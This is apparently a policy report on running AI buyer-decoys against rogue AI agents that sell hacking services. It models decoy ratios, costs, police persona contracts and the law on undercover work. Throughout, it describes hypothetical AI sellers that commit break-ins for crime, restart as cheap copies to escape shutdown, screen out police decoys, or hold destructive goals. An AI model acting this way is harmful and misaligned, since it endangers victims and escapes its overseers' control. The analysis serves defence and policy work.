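Fraud became unprofitable when the share of baiters reached 0.55 to 0.60, or between 1.2 and 1.5 baiters per victim. At a share of 0.30, the fraudster gained an average of 52.92 points per victim and lost an average of 32.33 per baiter. If those averages held at every share, the simple formula would put the break-even point at 0.62. The simulated fraudster broke even at a slightly lower share, probably because a fraudster that expects baiters also advances more slowly with real victims.

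Baiters collected the most information at a lower share. Disclosures peaked at about 81 per 1,000 contacts, near a share of 0.45. At 0.10, there were too few baiters to collect more than 39. At 0.80, the fraudster walked away from 78% of conversations, and only 3.5% of baiters obtained account details. A police force that mainly wants wallet addresses should therefore run fewer decoys than one that mainly wants deterrence.

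The researchers also varied how well the fraudster detects baiters and how well baiters imitate victims, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the baseline case, 22.9% of baiters obtained account details. The rate fell to 2.4% when detection was perfect and imitation stayed at baseline, and rose to 51.8% when imitation reached 0.75 and detection stayed at baseline. When both improved, it rose to 36.7%, and the researchers conclude that an arms race at equal pace favors the defender. But on the path they call equal, imitation is ahead of detection at every step after the start, and the path ends with imitation at 0.75 and detection at 0.50. The result is better evidence that defenders do well if they stay ahead. The fraudster's average earnings stayed between 12 and 20 points along all these paths, so in this model better imitation produces more information but little deterrence.

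All these results come from simulations, and the researchers warn that the exact thresholds depend on their assumptions. They tuned two of the costs to match a real scambaiting deployment but chose the signal probabilities themselves. Several assumptions also fit fraud better than a buyer sting. A fraudster that reveals an account to a baiter loses nothing more in that conversation, while a seller that accepts Anders's job could lose its server and savings, which should make it stop sooner. But an AI seller loses nothing by refusing Anders and can go back to selling break-ins, so it can keep listening to such clients for longer. The baiters in the model also pay no deposits. The share of 0.55 to 0.60 therefore can't be used to estimate how many buyer decoys would be enough. The gap between the best share for information and the best share for deterrence is more likely to apply to buyer stings,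 because it only requires sellers to become warier as decoys multiply.

### Spoiling a market on purpose

The theory behind spoiling a market dates from 1970, when the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars, or lemons, can drive out good ones. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $10,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, and at a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, who won't pay $6,000 for it. At a lower price, the owners of the better cars leave the market, so the same problem occurs at every price and nobody trades.

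In a sting, the seller can't tell decoys from real clients. It could try to cover its losses by charging more. With 20 decoys per real client, the established seller would have to earn about $110,000 from each real client to break even. Few real clients could pay that, but a decoy can agree to any price because it will never pay the full amount. Raising the price would therefore leave the seller with an even larger share of decoys.

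Franklin, Perrig and colleagues (2007), in *Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*, studied chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers. They proposed ruining that trade by having defenders open many accounts, build a good reputation for each and then sell worthless goods. According to Computerworld's *Social engineering*, they also suggested slandering criminals until they quit.

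In an example from Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a stolen card number costs the seller $1.00 to obtain and earns the buyer $1.50 on average, and 1,000 are on sale. Adding 1,000 worthless numbers cuts the average value to $0.75, which is less than the seller's cost, so trade stops. Adding just 500 would cut it to $1.00. One fake for every two real cards is enough because the profit on each card is so small. The established AI seller tolerates nine decoys per real client because its profit from a real client is nine times its loss to a decoy.

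Herley and Florêncio also raise the serious objection that criminals were already doing all of this to one another. Cheats known as rippers took payment and delivered nothing, yet the channels stayed busy. Using asking prices, Herley and Florêncio roughly estimate that 80% of the card numbers on sale could have come from rippers. They argue that successful criminals avoided rippers by dealing repeatedly with partners they knew, leaving the open channels to newcomers and cheats.

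An AI seller that dealt only with customers it knew would turn away most mass-casualty clients, which would help defenders. Rippers, who take deposits and deliver nothing, would also hinder these clients. If 80% of sellers were rippers, a real client would lose four deposits on average before finding a seller that did the work. But decoys that pay deposits would help fund the rippers and any other crimes they commit.

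There is little direct evidence that spoiling a criminal market works. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) describes how hard it is to study such tactics in the field and reports a pilot for testing them in the laboratory. In an online experiment reported in *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026), disrupting some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' sales and earnings, but attacks on their ratings were ineffective. Decoys are more like failed deliveries than false ratings, since they make a share of deals worthless. However, disrupting deliveries also helped a dominant seller to emerge. If decoys had the same effect, that seller might well be the one best at screening buyers, although police would then have one main target instead of many.

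### Britain's fake attack services

The closest real operation used fake sellers instead of fake buyers. DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters, let customers pay a few dollars a month to flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (National Crime Agency, March 2023) revealed that British officers had been running fake booter sites, which several thousand people had visited. People who registered got no attacks. Officers collected their details, planned to warn those in Britain, and passed the details of those abroad to foreign police. The agency also wanted customers to distrust every such service.

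*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,001 visits to the fake sites over two months around December 2022, when police also seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Visits peaked at 1,234 on December 30, but the fake sites were mostly inactive after about a week. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the seizures and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and the data can't separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures and arrests.

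The fake sites may have done more to change opinions than to reduce attacks. On Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, some users warned others to stay away from them. The belief that booters were legal, or that police ignored them, was much less common than five years earlier. This is modest evidence that fake sites make customers nervous, because there were few such posts and the agency had been posting on the forum too. There is no evidence that the fake sites reduced attacks for long.

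An earlier advertising campaign, which cost only a few thousand pounds, seems to have achieved more. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries continued to rise. The effect vanished soon after the campaign ended. Many booter customers are young, and a warning about the law could frighten them. An AI seller would need a different warning, about how many of its clients are decoys.

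### Few real clients, and sellers that can't count the decoys

The thresholds are ratios of decoys to real clients, so they require few decoys if real mass-casualty clients are rare, as they almost certainly are. If ten such clients approach AI sellers in a year, a ratio of nine to one takes 90 decoys, and 250 to one takes 2,500. Scambaiters face a much larger task. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites FBI figures of more than a million online crime complaints in 2025, so matching victims one for one could take over a million baiting conversations a year.

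The small totals assume that decoys approach the same sellers as real clients do. Suppose there are 100 sellers and all ten real clients choose the best known one. If police spread 90 decoys evenly, that seller gets about one decoy for ten real clients and has no reason to stop. With an even spread, police would need 90 decoys per seller, or 9,000 in all, to give that seller nine decoys per real client. Knowing where real clients look for help could therefore save police more effort than writing better personas.

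Rarity also makes it hard for a seller to learn the true share, and the seller acts on the share it believes in. Suppose it starts by treating every value of q as equally likely and then meets only decoys. After n decoys, its best estimate of q is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so it needs eight in a row to reach 0.9. At $5,500 each, those eight would cost the established seller $44,000. Even then, it might not realize they were decoys, because a platform that closes an account doesn't always explain why, and the seller may blame one of its break-ins instead of Anders.

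Fraudsters have a similar problem. Herley notes that they can learn how common victims are only by trial and error, because competitors have no reason to share results. In one example, a fraudster overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the gain relative to cost fivefold, and thinks he can rank people correctly 99% of the time when he actually does so 90% of the time. He earns nearly 7,000 times less than he expected. A seller this optimistic keeps selling until it is ruined, and by then it may already have helped a real client.

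Defenders would have to tell sellers about the decoys to deter them before they accept a client. The National Crime Agency announced that it ran fake sites but refused to say how many. The same approach could work well here because real clients are rare. At the established seller's threshold, a seller that expects one or two real clients a year would stop if it believed there were as few as 20 decoys. Police could also claim more decoys than they run, but sellers that took several clients of this kind and lost nothing would have reason to doubt the claim and might tell others.

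### The most reckless seller

A client planning a mass-casualty attack needs only one willing seller. Suppose 99 out of 100 sellers stop selling once there are nine decoys per real client, and the last one stops at 250. With 20 decoys per real client, 99 sellers would refuse, but a client who kept asking would find the remaining one after about 50 attempts on average. An AI assistant could make those attempts in an afternoon. Refusals would still stop clients who give up easily, but in this example defenders would need 250 decoys per real client to deter every seller.

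The hundredth seller could be a copy that is easy to replace, or an agent with five days' rent left, which loses little in a shutdown because it is about to stop running anyway. It could also be an agent that wants the attack to happen. No decoy share the police could afford would deter that agent, because its V includes the deaths as well as the fee. In Ånestrand's scenario, 3% of rogue agents had destructive goals. Some sellers may also accept because they never consider the risk.

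Sellers may respond unevenly to decoys, as booter operators did to police seizures. Of the 48 services that police seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that these services reported, survived both rounds. Vu and colleagues suggest that such operations may drive out only the less committed operators. They studied seizures rather than buyer stings, but decoys would probably also drive out the most cautious sellers first.

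Reckless sellers are at least easier to catch. In the fraud simulations, 33% of baiters obtained account details from fraudsters that never walked away, compared with 10% from cautious ones. Other simulations covered whole campaigns, in which a fraudster started with 50 payment accounts and lost one each time it disclosed the details. The fraudster ran out of accounts in every campaign, but mainly because the defenders had 1,000 identities and neither side could buy more. So decoys that persuade 99 out of 100 sellers to refuse could also identify the one that still sells.

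Catching that seller achieves little if it can restart for $100. But suppose hosting companies, exchanges and email providers made new accounts harder to open, raising the cost of each restart to $5,000. Even if the copy still spent only $100 on each client, its threshold would fall from about 250 decoys per real client to about ten. Against such a seller, this change could do as much as adding 240 decoys for every real client.

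## What decoys cost defenders and sellers

Suppose five real mass-casualty clients look for an AI seller in a given year. If they all go to the established seller, which stops selling at nine decoys per real client, police need 45 decoys. If they go to easily replaced copies that test their buyers and stop at about 2,000 per real client, police need 10,000. In both cases, the AI model is the cheapest part of a decoy, far cheaper than phone numbers, payments and human reviewers.

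### What the model costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). The model stores nothing between replies, so the software has to send it the persona's instructions and the whole conversation for each new reply.

Say that Anders and a seller exchange 200 messages of 100 tokens each, and that his biography and rules take up 3,000 tokens. The model writes 100 replies. For the first it reads the instructions and one message, and for the last it reads the instructions and 199 messages. Over the whole conversation that makes:

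- instructions: 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 input tokens
- earlier messages: (1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199) × 100 = 1,000,000 input tokens
- replies: 100 × 100 = 10,000 output tokens

The table uses assumed round prices, not any company's list prices. With *caching*, the provider stores its work on text the model has already read and charges less to reuse it, here a tenth of the normal price. Only about 23,000 of the 1.3 million input tokens are new text, so caching can cut the input bill by almost 90%.

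| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Conversation without caching | With full caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight model | $0.30 | $1 | $0.40 | $0.06 |
| Leading closed model | $5 | $25 | $6.75 | $1.00 |

Anders would get little of this discount because providers usually delete the stored work after minutes or hours, and 200 messages over two weeks is only about 14 a day. If every persona shared the same 2,000 tokens of general rules, constant use would keep those rules stored. But this would save only about 14% of the input cost, and identical rules would make the personas easier to link. Police who run an open-weight model on their own machines can keep the stored work for as long as they like.

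Conversation length matters more because each reply resends everything before it, so doubling a long conversation nearly quadruples its cost. On the cheap model, a conversation of 44 messages, the average for CHATTERBOX's longer exchanges with fraudsters, would cost about 4 cents. CHATTERBOX's longest exchange, at 487 messages, would cost about $2.

A leading closed model would probably refuse to play Anders, so the relevant price is the cheap model's. Adding a second model that rereads the conversation before approving each message roughly doubles the cost per decoy, to about $0.80. Even if real prices are ten times higher than assumed, the models cost less than $10 per decoy.

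A commercial fraud operation has already run personas on this scale. Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people* describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 personas on a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, they produced about 2.36 million messages, more than twice as many as 10,000 decoys would send at 100 replies each. But the studio ran the apps, so its personas needed no phone numbers or forum accounts, and its users paid to keep chatting. It still had to hire people for live video calls. Anthropic discovered the operation and banned the accounts behind it. It could also ban a police force that used its models without permission.

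### The rest of the bill

The other costs are harder to estimate, so every figure in the next table except the model cost is a guess. The table covers two kinds of decoy. The full version behaves like Anders, placing small orders first, and a person checks every message it sends. The stripped-down version asks for the dangerous work without buying anything first, and a person checks only its replies to technical questions.

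| Item | Full decoy | Stripped-down decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Model use, including the second model | $1 | $1 |
| Phone number, email, forum account and wallet | $20 | $20 |
| Human review, at $60 an hour | $100 (100 replies, one minute each) | $20 (10 replies, two minutes each) |
| Small orders | $180 (three at $60) | None |
| Legal and senior approval | $100 (one hour) | $20,000 for the whole operation |
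| Total per decoy | $401 | $41, plus a share of the approval |

The $20 is based on each decoy having a new set of accounts. If decoys shared accounts, as CHATTERBOX's personas did, they would cost less but be easier to link. A forum account with a year of posts would cost more.

Review also requires staff that a police force may not have. With 10,000 full decoys, reviewers would have to read a million replies. At a minute each, that would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people.

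Approving a decoy could cost almost nothing or more than all its other expenses combined. Depending partly on the law, a lawyer and a commander might approve one plan covering every conversation, or they might have to consider each target separately. At an hour per decoy, 10,000 approvals would cost $1 million.

Police spend little if they only have to show money. Many blockchains are public, so a persona can prove that it controls a wallet containing $15,000, much as the Moldovan police used cash in a bank to prove they had the money. If 20 decoys share each wallet, 10,000 decoys need 500 wallets holding $7.5 million in total. At 5% interest, tying up that much for two weeks costs about $14,000 if none of it is stolen.

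Paying for the small orders is much more expensive, and the money goes to the seller. Three $60 orders keep an agent that costs $40 a day running for four and a half days. They total more than three times what the agent in the blog post earned in 79 days. Ten thousand full decoys would give sellers $1.8 million, enough to run 123 such agents for a year. These orders don't change whether a seller should accept the last request, because it keeps the money either way. But they could fund sellers that would otherwise have run out of money, and those sellers break into computers for other customers. Against cheap copies, police would therefore do better to skip the small orders, even if Anders becomes less convincing.

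Deposits cost more. If a tenth of 10,000 decoys pass a copy's test and each of those pays a $5,000 deposit, police spend $5 million. Both decoy totals, 45 and 10,000, are based on sellers keeping nothing from deposits.

Using AI instead of officers roughly halves the cost of an approach, from about $880 to $400, a smaller saving than token prices alone would suggest. An officer who costs $150,000 a year and makes 260 approaches in that time costs about $580 per approach. A full AI decoy replaces this with $101 of model use and review, but the accounts, orders and approval still cost $300. Only the stripped-down version is cheap, mostly because it omits the purchases and most of the supervision.

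### What police have paid for AI personas

American police have bought something close to a ready-made set of personas. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* used dozens of public records requests to investigate Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes Overwatch as a combination of existing technologies. One part scans social media for signs of crime, and another runs personas that chat with suspects, each with its own accounts and AI-generated profile pictures.

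The personas in Massive Blue's sales material include a shy 14-year-old boy called Jason, a pimp, a money launderer and a lonely divorced activist called Heidi. Civil-liberties groups objected most to the personas aimed at protesters. None resembles a buyer like Anders, but they do much the same job of building trust with a stranger through messages.

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for AI personas. According to Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, a state grant against human trafficking paid for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation. That is at least $7,200 per persona. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars, or about $10,000 for each of 50 personas. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 for a pilot and did not renew it.

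At $0.40 each, $360,000 would buy 900,000 conversations on the cheap model, so the county can't have been paying mainly for AI unless its personas held hundreds of thousands of conversations. It was presumably paying for the scanning, the software, Massive Blue's staff and the company's profit. One persona can also serve as several decoys. If each of the 50 personas approached 20 sellers, the contract price would come to $360 per decoy, close to the estimate for a full decoy.

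404 Media reported that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of the summer of 2024. Criminal Legal News reported that the sheriff had made none after six months of use, though his office was following a lead on an arson. When a county supervisor asked how the program worked, the chief deputy declined to give details, citing trade secrets. *AI Big Brother Is Watching and Conversing With You* points out that agencies may have kept arrests confidential or only just started using the product.

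Outsiders have had little success finding out more. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked the county for records including any case reports that involved Overwatch. The county released mostly emails in 2024. Koebler appealed for the missing presentations and attachments, but the county closed the request when it got no answer to a question about the appeal. He discussed the personas in an August 2026 radio interview, WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*. No arrest credited to Overwatch seems to have become public since the first report.

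Arizona now offers less grant money for such contracts. In 2023 a state anti-trafficking program awarded up to $500,000 per agency, according to Arizona DEMA (2023), the state's emergency management department. For the 2027 fiscal year, Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Anti-Human Trafficking Grant Fund* (2026) lists no new appropriation, with $783,423.92 left to distribute and a limit of $75,000 per agency. It isn't clear that either source paid for Overwatch, but a county making the same purchase as Pinal could now get only about a fifth of the price from the fund.

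The same kind of grant also pays for human police work. The Yavapai County Sheriff's Office's *State Appropriation through DEMA to fight Human Trafficking* shows that $500,000 covered a range of expenses there, including vehicles, training, a screening program in the jail, overtime for stings on buyers, and three quarters of the pay of two full-time detectives. For a force that expects only a handful of AI sellers, two detectives who can also investigate other crimes may be a better use of the money.

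Police have had more visible success when officers chat with suspects themselves. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Operation Chatter Box* (2026) reports that San Diego County officers who posed online for nine days made 15 arrests. The operation is unrelated to the CHATTERBOX research system. In Michigan, an officer posed as a 15-year-old boy with an AI-generated profile photo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). The officer exchanged messages with a suspect for days before the arrest and used facial recognition software to help identify him. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes software that changes the apparent age of human officers.

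The comparison is unfair to Overwatch because the crimes are different and the suspect in the Michigan case wrote first. Arrests are also the wrong measure for a sting on software. Still, the Overwatch contracts suggest that a police force buying personas from a company would pay for much more than tokens. They are weak evidence about whether personas work, since nobody has published how many people the personas approached or what those people revealed.

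### What a decoy costs the seller

An AI seller has a bill of its own. It pays for the same 200-message conversation, from $0.40 on the cheap model to $6.75 on the leading one. The threshold of about 2,000 decoys per real client assumed that the copy's test was free. If the test costs s per client, four fifths of real clients pass and a tenth of decoys do, the threshold becomes

(0.8 × (V − c) − s) ÷ (0.1 × (L + c) + s)

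For the copy, with V = $50,000 and both L and c at $100, spending $0.40 on the test hardly changes the answer, but spending $6.75 lowers it to about 1,500. So a decoy that forces the seller to use an expensive model helps somewhat even when it fails the test. The seller can avoid most of this cost by starting every conversation on a cheap model and switching only for clients who look promising.

A decoy also wastes the work a seller does for it, and for research or code that cost is again mostly tokens. A seller that spends $500 on a client is probably paying for something AI can't supply, such as stolen credentials or a rented network.

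The third item is the loss of the seller's identity. A new copy of the agent needs a server, an email address, a forum account and a phone number, and the accounts may cost about $20, as they do for a decoy. An established seller loses much more, because the new copy doesn't inherit its reputation, regular customers or any money an exchange has frozen.

### Forty-five decoys against ten thousand

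Each decoy the established seller accepts costs it $5,500 (L plus c). Each one the copy accepts costs it $200, but only one decoy in ten passes the copy's test, so the copy loses an average of $20 per decoy sent. The table uses these figures and the two kinds of decoy. The sellers' losses in it are maximums, which assume that they keep accepting every client who passes.

| | 45 decoys, established seller | 10,000 decoys, copies that test buyers |
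|---|---|---|
| Cost of full decoys | $18,000 | $4 million |
| Cost of stripped-down decoys | $22,000 | $430,000 |
| Software and monitoring, at Pinal County's price | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Sellers' largest possible loss to decoys | $248,000 | $200,000 |
| Average loss per decoy | $5,500 | $20 |

The sellers' losses are similar in the two columns because each case has five real clients and uses just enough decoys to cancel the profit from them. The number of decoys needed to inflict that loss differs. Against the established seller, a full decoy does nearly 14 times as much damage as it costs to run. Against the copies, a full decoy costs 20 times the damage it does, and even the stripped-down version costs twice the damage it does.

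The first column is less favorable if the software costs $360,000, as it did in Pinal County. Spread over 45 decoys, that adds $8,000 to each, which is more than the seller loses. A force could reduce this by using the system for later operations or sharing it with others. Forty-five decoys are also enough only if police know which seller the five clients will choose. Covering 100 established sellers would take 4,500 decoys, which would cost $1.8 million for the full version.

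Stripped-down decoys would probably fail the test more often, so police would need more of them. If only 5% passed instead of 10%, police would need 20,000 decoys instead of 10,000. These would cost about $840,000, still around a fifth of the price of 10,000 full ones. The saving would disappear only if the pass rate fell to about 1%. But a seller could avoid all 20,000 by turning away every buyer who skipped the small orders, though it would also lose some real clients.

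A government could reasonably spend four million dollars on decoys if it believed they would work, even if the sellers lost less, because one successful attack would do far more harm. The relative costs matter more for how long each side could continue. Copies that lose $20 per decoy can outlast a police budget, but the established seller would be ruined while the cost to the police was still small.

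### Which of these costs better AI would cut

Cheaper and better models would save defenders little on tokens, which are already a tiny part of the cost. They might save on review if filters became reliable enough to screen most messages without a person. That would cut up to $100 from the cost of a full decoy, but police may keep paying people to read the messages because somebody would still be responsible if a persona taught a rogue agent something dangerous. Better AI wouldn't reduce what defenders spend on small orders or deposits. It also wouldn't speed up approval much, because a person has to accept the blame if the operation goes wrong.

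AI can cut more of the seller's costs than the defender's. If better models reduced what the copy spends on each client from $100 to $10, its threshold with the test would rise from about 2,000 decoys per real client to about 3,600, and defenders would need 18,000 decoys for five clients instead of 10,000. A better test would raise the number further. So if nothing else changed, progress in AI would probably favor sellers that are easy to replace. It would do much less to reduce losses from frozen money and damaged reputation, which make up most of what the established seller has at stake.

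Defenders have their clearest advantage in getting accounts. Stricter identity checks make new accounts more expensive for everyone, but police can ask a phone company for numbers or an email provider for an exemption, while a rogue agent has to get past the checks. Police lose this advantage on criminal forums, where the administrators are unlikely to help them.

If such checks raised the copy's loss in a shutdown from $100 to $5,000, police would need about 390 decoys for five real clients, rather than 10,000, even with the copy's test in place. Full decoys would then cost $157,000 instead of $4 million, and each would cost the seller $510 on average, more than the $401 police spent on it. Hosting companies and their honest customers would bear most of the cost of the checks.

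## Who may lawfully run such an operation

Whether a persona may lawfully ask a seller for help with a mass killing depends partly on who runs it. A police force would need approval first, and with it the message would usually be lawful. A hosting company or a volunteer sending the same message would have nobody to approve it in advance, so they would depend on a prosecutor accepting their reasons afterward. No court seems to have ruled on an AI persona that approaches an AI seller, and existing rules were mostly meant for people.

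### What the FBI would have to approve

Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the FBI's rules, *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*, in 2002. They are internal Department of Justice instructions, so a defendant can't enforce them in court. They define an undercover operation as a series of related contacts in which an employee uses a false identity, generally including more than three with whoever is under investigation. Several online messages can count as one contact, depending on the gaps between them and whether the subject changes. Anders's three orders and his final request, spread over two weeks, would probably count as four contacts.

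The head of a field office can approve a simple operation for six months, extend it to a year, and spend up to $50,000. The FBI's director can change that limit, so it may be higher now. The 45 full decoys for the established seller, at about $18,000, would be well under the limit. But ten deposits of $5,000 would use up all of it. Other features of the operation would send the decision to headquarters:

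| What the operation involves | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| An invented buyer and small lawful orders, within the limits on time and money | The head of the field office |
| Putting public money into a bank or other financial institution, which may include a cryptocurrency exchange | FBI headquarters |
| A fake company that the FBI owns | The director or an assistant director, after a committee review |
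| Hiring the seller to break into a real company's records | An assistant director, after a committee review |
| A significant risk of violence or of significant financial loss | The director, the deputy director or a designated executive assistant director, after a committee review |

The last three rows are examples of what the guidelines call *sensitive circumstances*. The committee consists of FBI staff and Justice Department lawyers, who normally have to agree before they recommend an operation. They also need a letter from a federal prosecutor who has reviewed the plan and will prosecute any good case that comes out of it. If the seller is an AI, there may be nobody to prosecute. The operation could still be approved, because the guidelines also accept detecting and preventing crimes as reasons for undercover work.

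Anders's request for a way into a supplier's records is *otherwise illegal activity*, meaning activity that would be a crime if a private person did it without authorization. An official can approve it to obtain evidence that is not reasonably available in another way, to keep a cover identity credible, or to prevent death or serious injury. An AI seller might break in minutes after accepting the request, so whoever approves the operation should assume that the break-in will happen. The FBI could protect real companies by inventing the supplier too and running its computers, but that would probably require a fake company, which the committee would also have to review.

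The guidelines also forbid undercover employees to instigate a crime unless the operation meets safeguards against entrapment. Anders raises the massacre himself, so the operation must meet them. It must be reasonably clear to the target that the activity is illegal, the inducement must be justifiable for that kind of crime, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the offer will reveal illegal activity. In addition, either the FBI must have a reasonable indication that the target already does, or is likely to do, this or something similar, or the opportunity must be one that would attract only people who are already willing.

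A seller that advertises hacking is clearly willing to commit crimes, but hacking is probably not "similar" to helping with mass murder. A persona that posts its request and waits for offers would be easier to justify legally than one that writes to every seller on a forum. The director can waive this last requirement in writing to protect life or prevent other serious harm. The FBI is unlikely to have a much stronger case for a waiver than a sting meant to prevent mass killings.

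These safeguards protect people, not software. Some of the targets may turn out to be people, so the FBI would have to plan as if all of them were.

### One approval for thousands of conversations

The guidelines do not require a separate application for each target. An application describes the suspected crime or criminal enterprise, the cover, anyone known to be involved, the duration and the expected expenses. The FBI used one invented cryptocurrency company to deal with several firms. One application could similarly describe a forum, a set of personas and a budget, so $20,000 to approve a whole operation is a more realistic estimate than an hour of legal work per decoy.

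The supervision that comes with approval is much harder to apply to thousands of conversations. Before an operation, a supervisor must discuss the expected conduct with each undercover employee, who must also be instructed in the law of entrapment. During the operation, the head of the field office reviews the employees' conduct. An AI model is neither an employee nor an informant, and the guidelines generally don't cover informants. The sensible reading is that the officer who runs the software is the undercover employee, but that officer might then answer for a thousand conversations without having read most of them.

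A model could also create a sensitive circumstance by improvising. It might make false claims about what a real third person has done, or play a doctor, lawyer, member of the clergy or journalist when there is a significant risk that somebody will confide in the persona. An officer knows to avoid these roles, but a model might make Anders a doctor to explain how he knows his way around a hospital. The Intercept's *The FBI's Own Watchdog Signs Off on Agents Impersonating Journalists* (2016) describes an interim policy that made posing as a journalist especially hard to approve. The head of the field office, the review committee and the FBI's deputy director all had to agree, after consultation with the deputy attorney general. The fixed biography should therefore give Anders an ordinary job, and the rules should stop the model from naming real people.

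A person must also carry out the duty to discourage violence. Undercover employees who learn that people under investigation intend a violent crime must try to talk them out of it. If a seller mentions another client with a plan like Anders's, the software should alert an officer immediately, because that client may be a real person.

Some evidence suggests that the FBI follows these rules. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) found comparatively few breaches in undercover operations but many in the handling of informants. That review is two decades old, and the operations it examined were small enough for supervisors to follow. With 10,000 decoys and a million replies, supervisors could read only a sample. A cautious approval might cover 50 conversations,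 require a lawyer to read them all, and allow more only if the results were acceptable. This would fit the existing rules, which require a report on results before an extension.

The guidelines don't bind a county sheriff who runs personas without the FBI. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that the United States has no consistent national framework for police use of AI and that state rules are limited and uneven. One force could therefore need a committee's approval for a persona that another could use with only a purchase order.

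### Companies, researchers and volunteers

The Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) offers American companies some guidance by answering questions from security firms that watch criminal forums. It has no legal force and covers only federal criminal law and computer-crime forums. Within those limits, reading a forum carries practically no risk of prosecution. Using an invented identity is also normally lawful, as long as the company doesn't pose as a real person or a government official and enters the forum with a login that the operators issued. Asking general questions adds a little risk, and sending a message that appears to ask somebody to commit a crime adds substantially more.

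A company could safely place Anders's first order, for a summary of published papers. His final request is far outside what the guidance treats as safe. A federal statute makes it a crime to solicit a violent felony, but only when the solicitor intends another person to commit it. A company running a decoy has no such intent, and an AI seller is not a person. These are good defenses, but the company would have to explain them to investigators who have just read its request for help with mass murder. Many states also have their own solicitation laws.

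The federal law on hoaxes may be a bigger problem. It punishes deliberately conveying false information that a terrorist attack or certain other serious crimes will happen, in circumstances where somebody might reasonably believe it. A persona that announces a massacre comes close to that description, and a more convincing persona comes closer. The law exempts authorized work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for private parties. Prosecutors have mostly used it for things like fake bomb threats and envelopes of harmless powder, so it is uncertain whether they would apply it to a decoy.

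Winning the seller's trust carries risks too. The 2020 guidance warns that technical advice about malicious software can amount to aiding a crime if forum members use it to break into a network, even if the adviser didn't intend to help with that break-in. It tells companies not to provide true, useful information that could advance a crime. A privately run persona that corrects a seller's mistake could therefore make the seller more dangerous and get the persona's operators prosecuted.

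Paying the seller may also be illegal. Prosecutors have not typically charged companies for buying back their own stolen data, but Anders would be paying for something else. It is a crime to pay a group that the buyer knows is a designated foreign terrorist organization, whatever the buyer's motive. The Treasury can also fine a buyer who did not know that the seller was on a US sanctions list. It is unclear whether the Treasury could put an AI seller on such a list. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software that nobody owned or controlled. But the seller's wallet might belong to a sanctioned person, so a private operation should at least have software check every address against the Treasury's list before paying.

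The guidance recommends writing rules and having a lawyer check them, keeping full records, and contacting the FBI or Secret Service before starting. A company that receives other people's stolen data should isolate it, stop reading it, and contact the police or the data's owner. Taking these precautions does not give a company permission to run the operation, and the Department of Justice tells companies to be prepared for an investigation because federal agents may not be able to easily tell them from criminals.

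University researchers and volunteers are subject to the same criminal law but have fewer lawyers to advise them. An ethics board's approval of a study is no defense to a criminal charge. The scambaiting researchers avoided the worst of these problems because their personas never asked anybody to hurt people. Swarmchasers, the volunteers who contacted the agents on Tencent's servers, offered the agents a free service and asked for nothing illegal.

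Hosting companies and AI companies have more power over a seller than other private parties do, and they don't need a buyer persona to use it. A hosting company can investigate a suspicious customer under its terms of service, and an AI company can search conversations on its own servers for misuse of its models. Both can close accounts. The safest arrangement would probably be for police to make any alarming requests to the seller while companies trace and close accounts. If police direct a company's personas, courts may treat the company as an agent of the police and hold it to the same limits.

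### Britain and the European Union

British law regulates undercover work in detail, but its central definition fits AI personas badly. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a covert human intelligence source is a *person* who establishes or maintains a relationship with another *person* for a covert purpose, such as obtaining information. The AI persona Anders is not a person, and the seller may not be one either. Police could argue that the officer behind the software is the source. That argument works well if the officer reads and sends the messages, but less well if a model runs a thousand conversations overnight.

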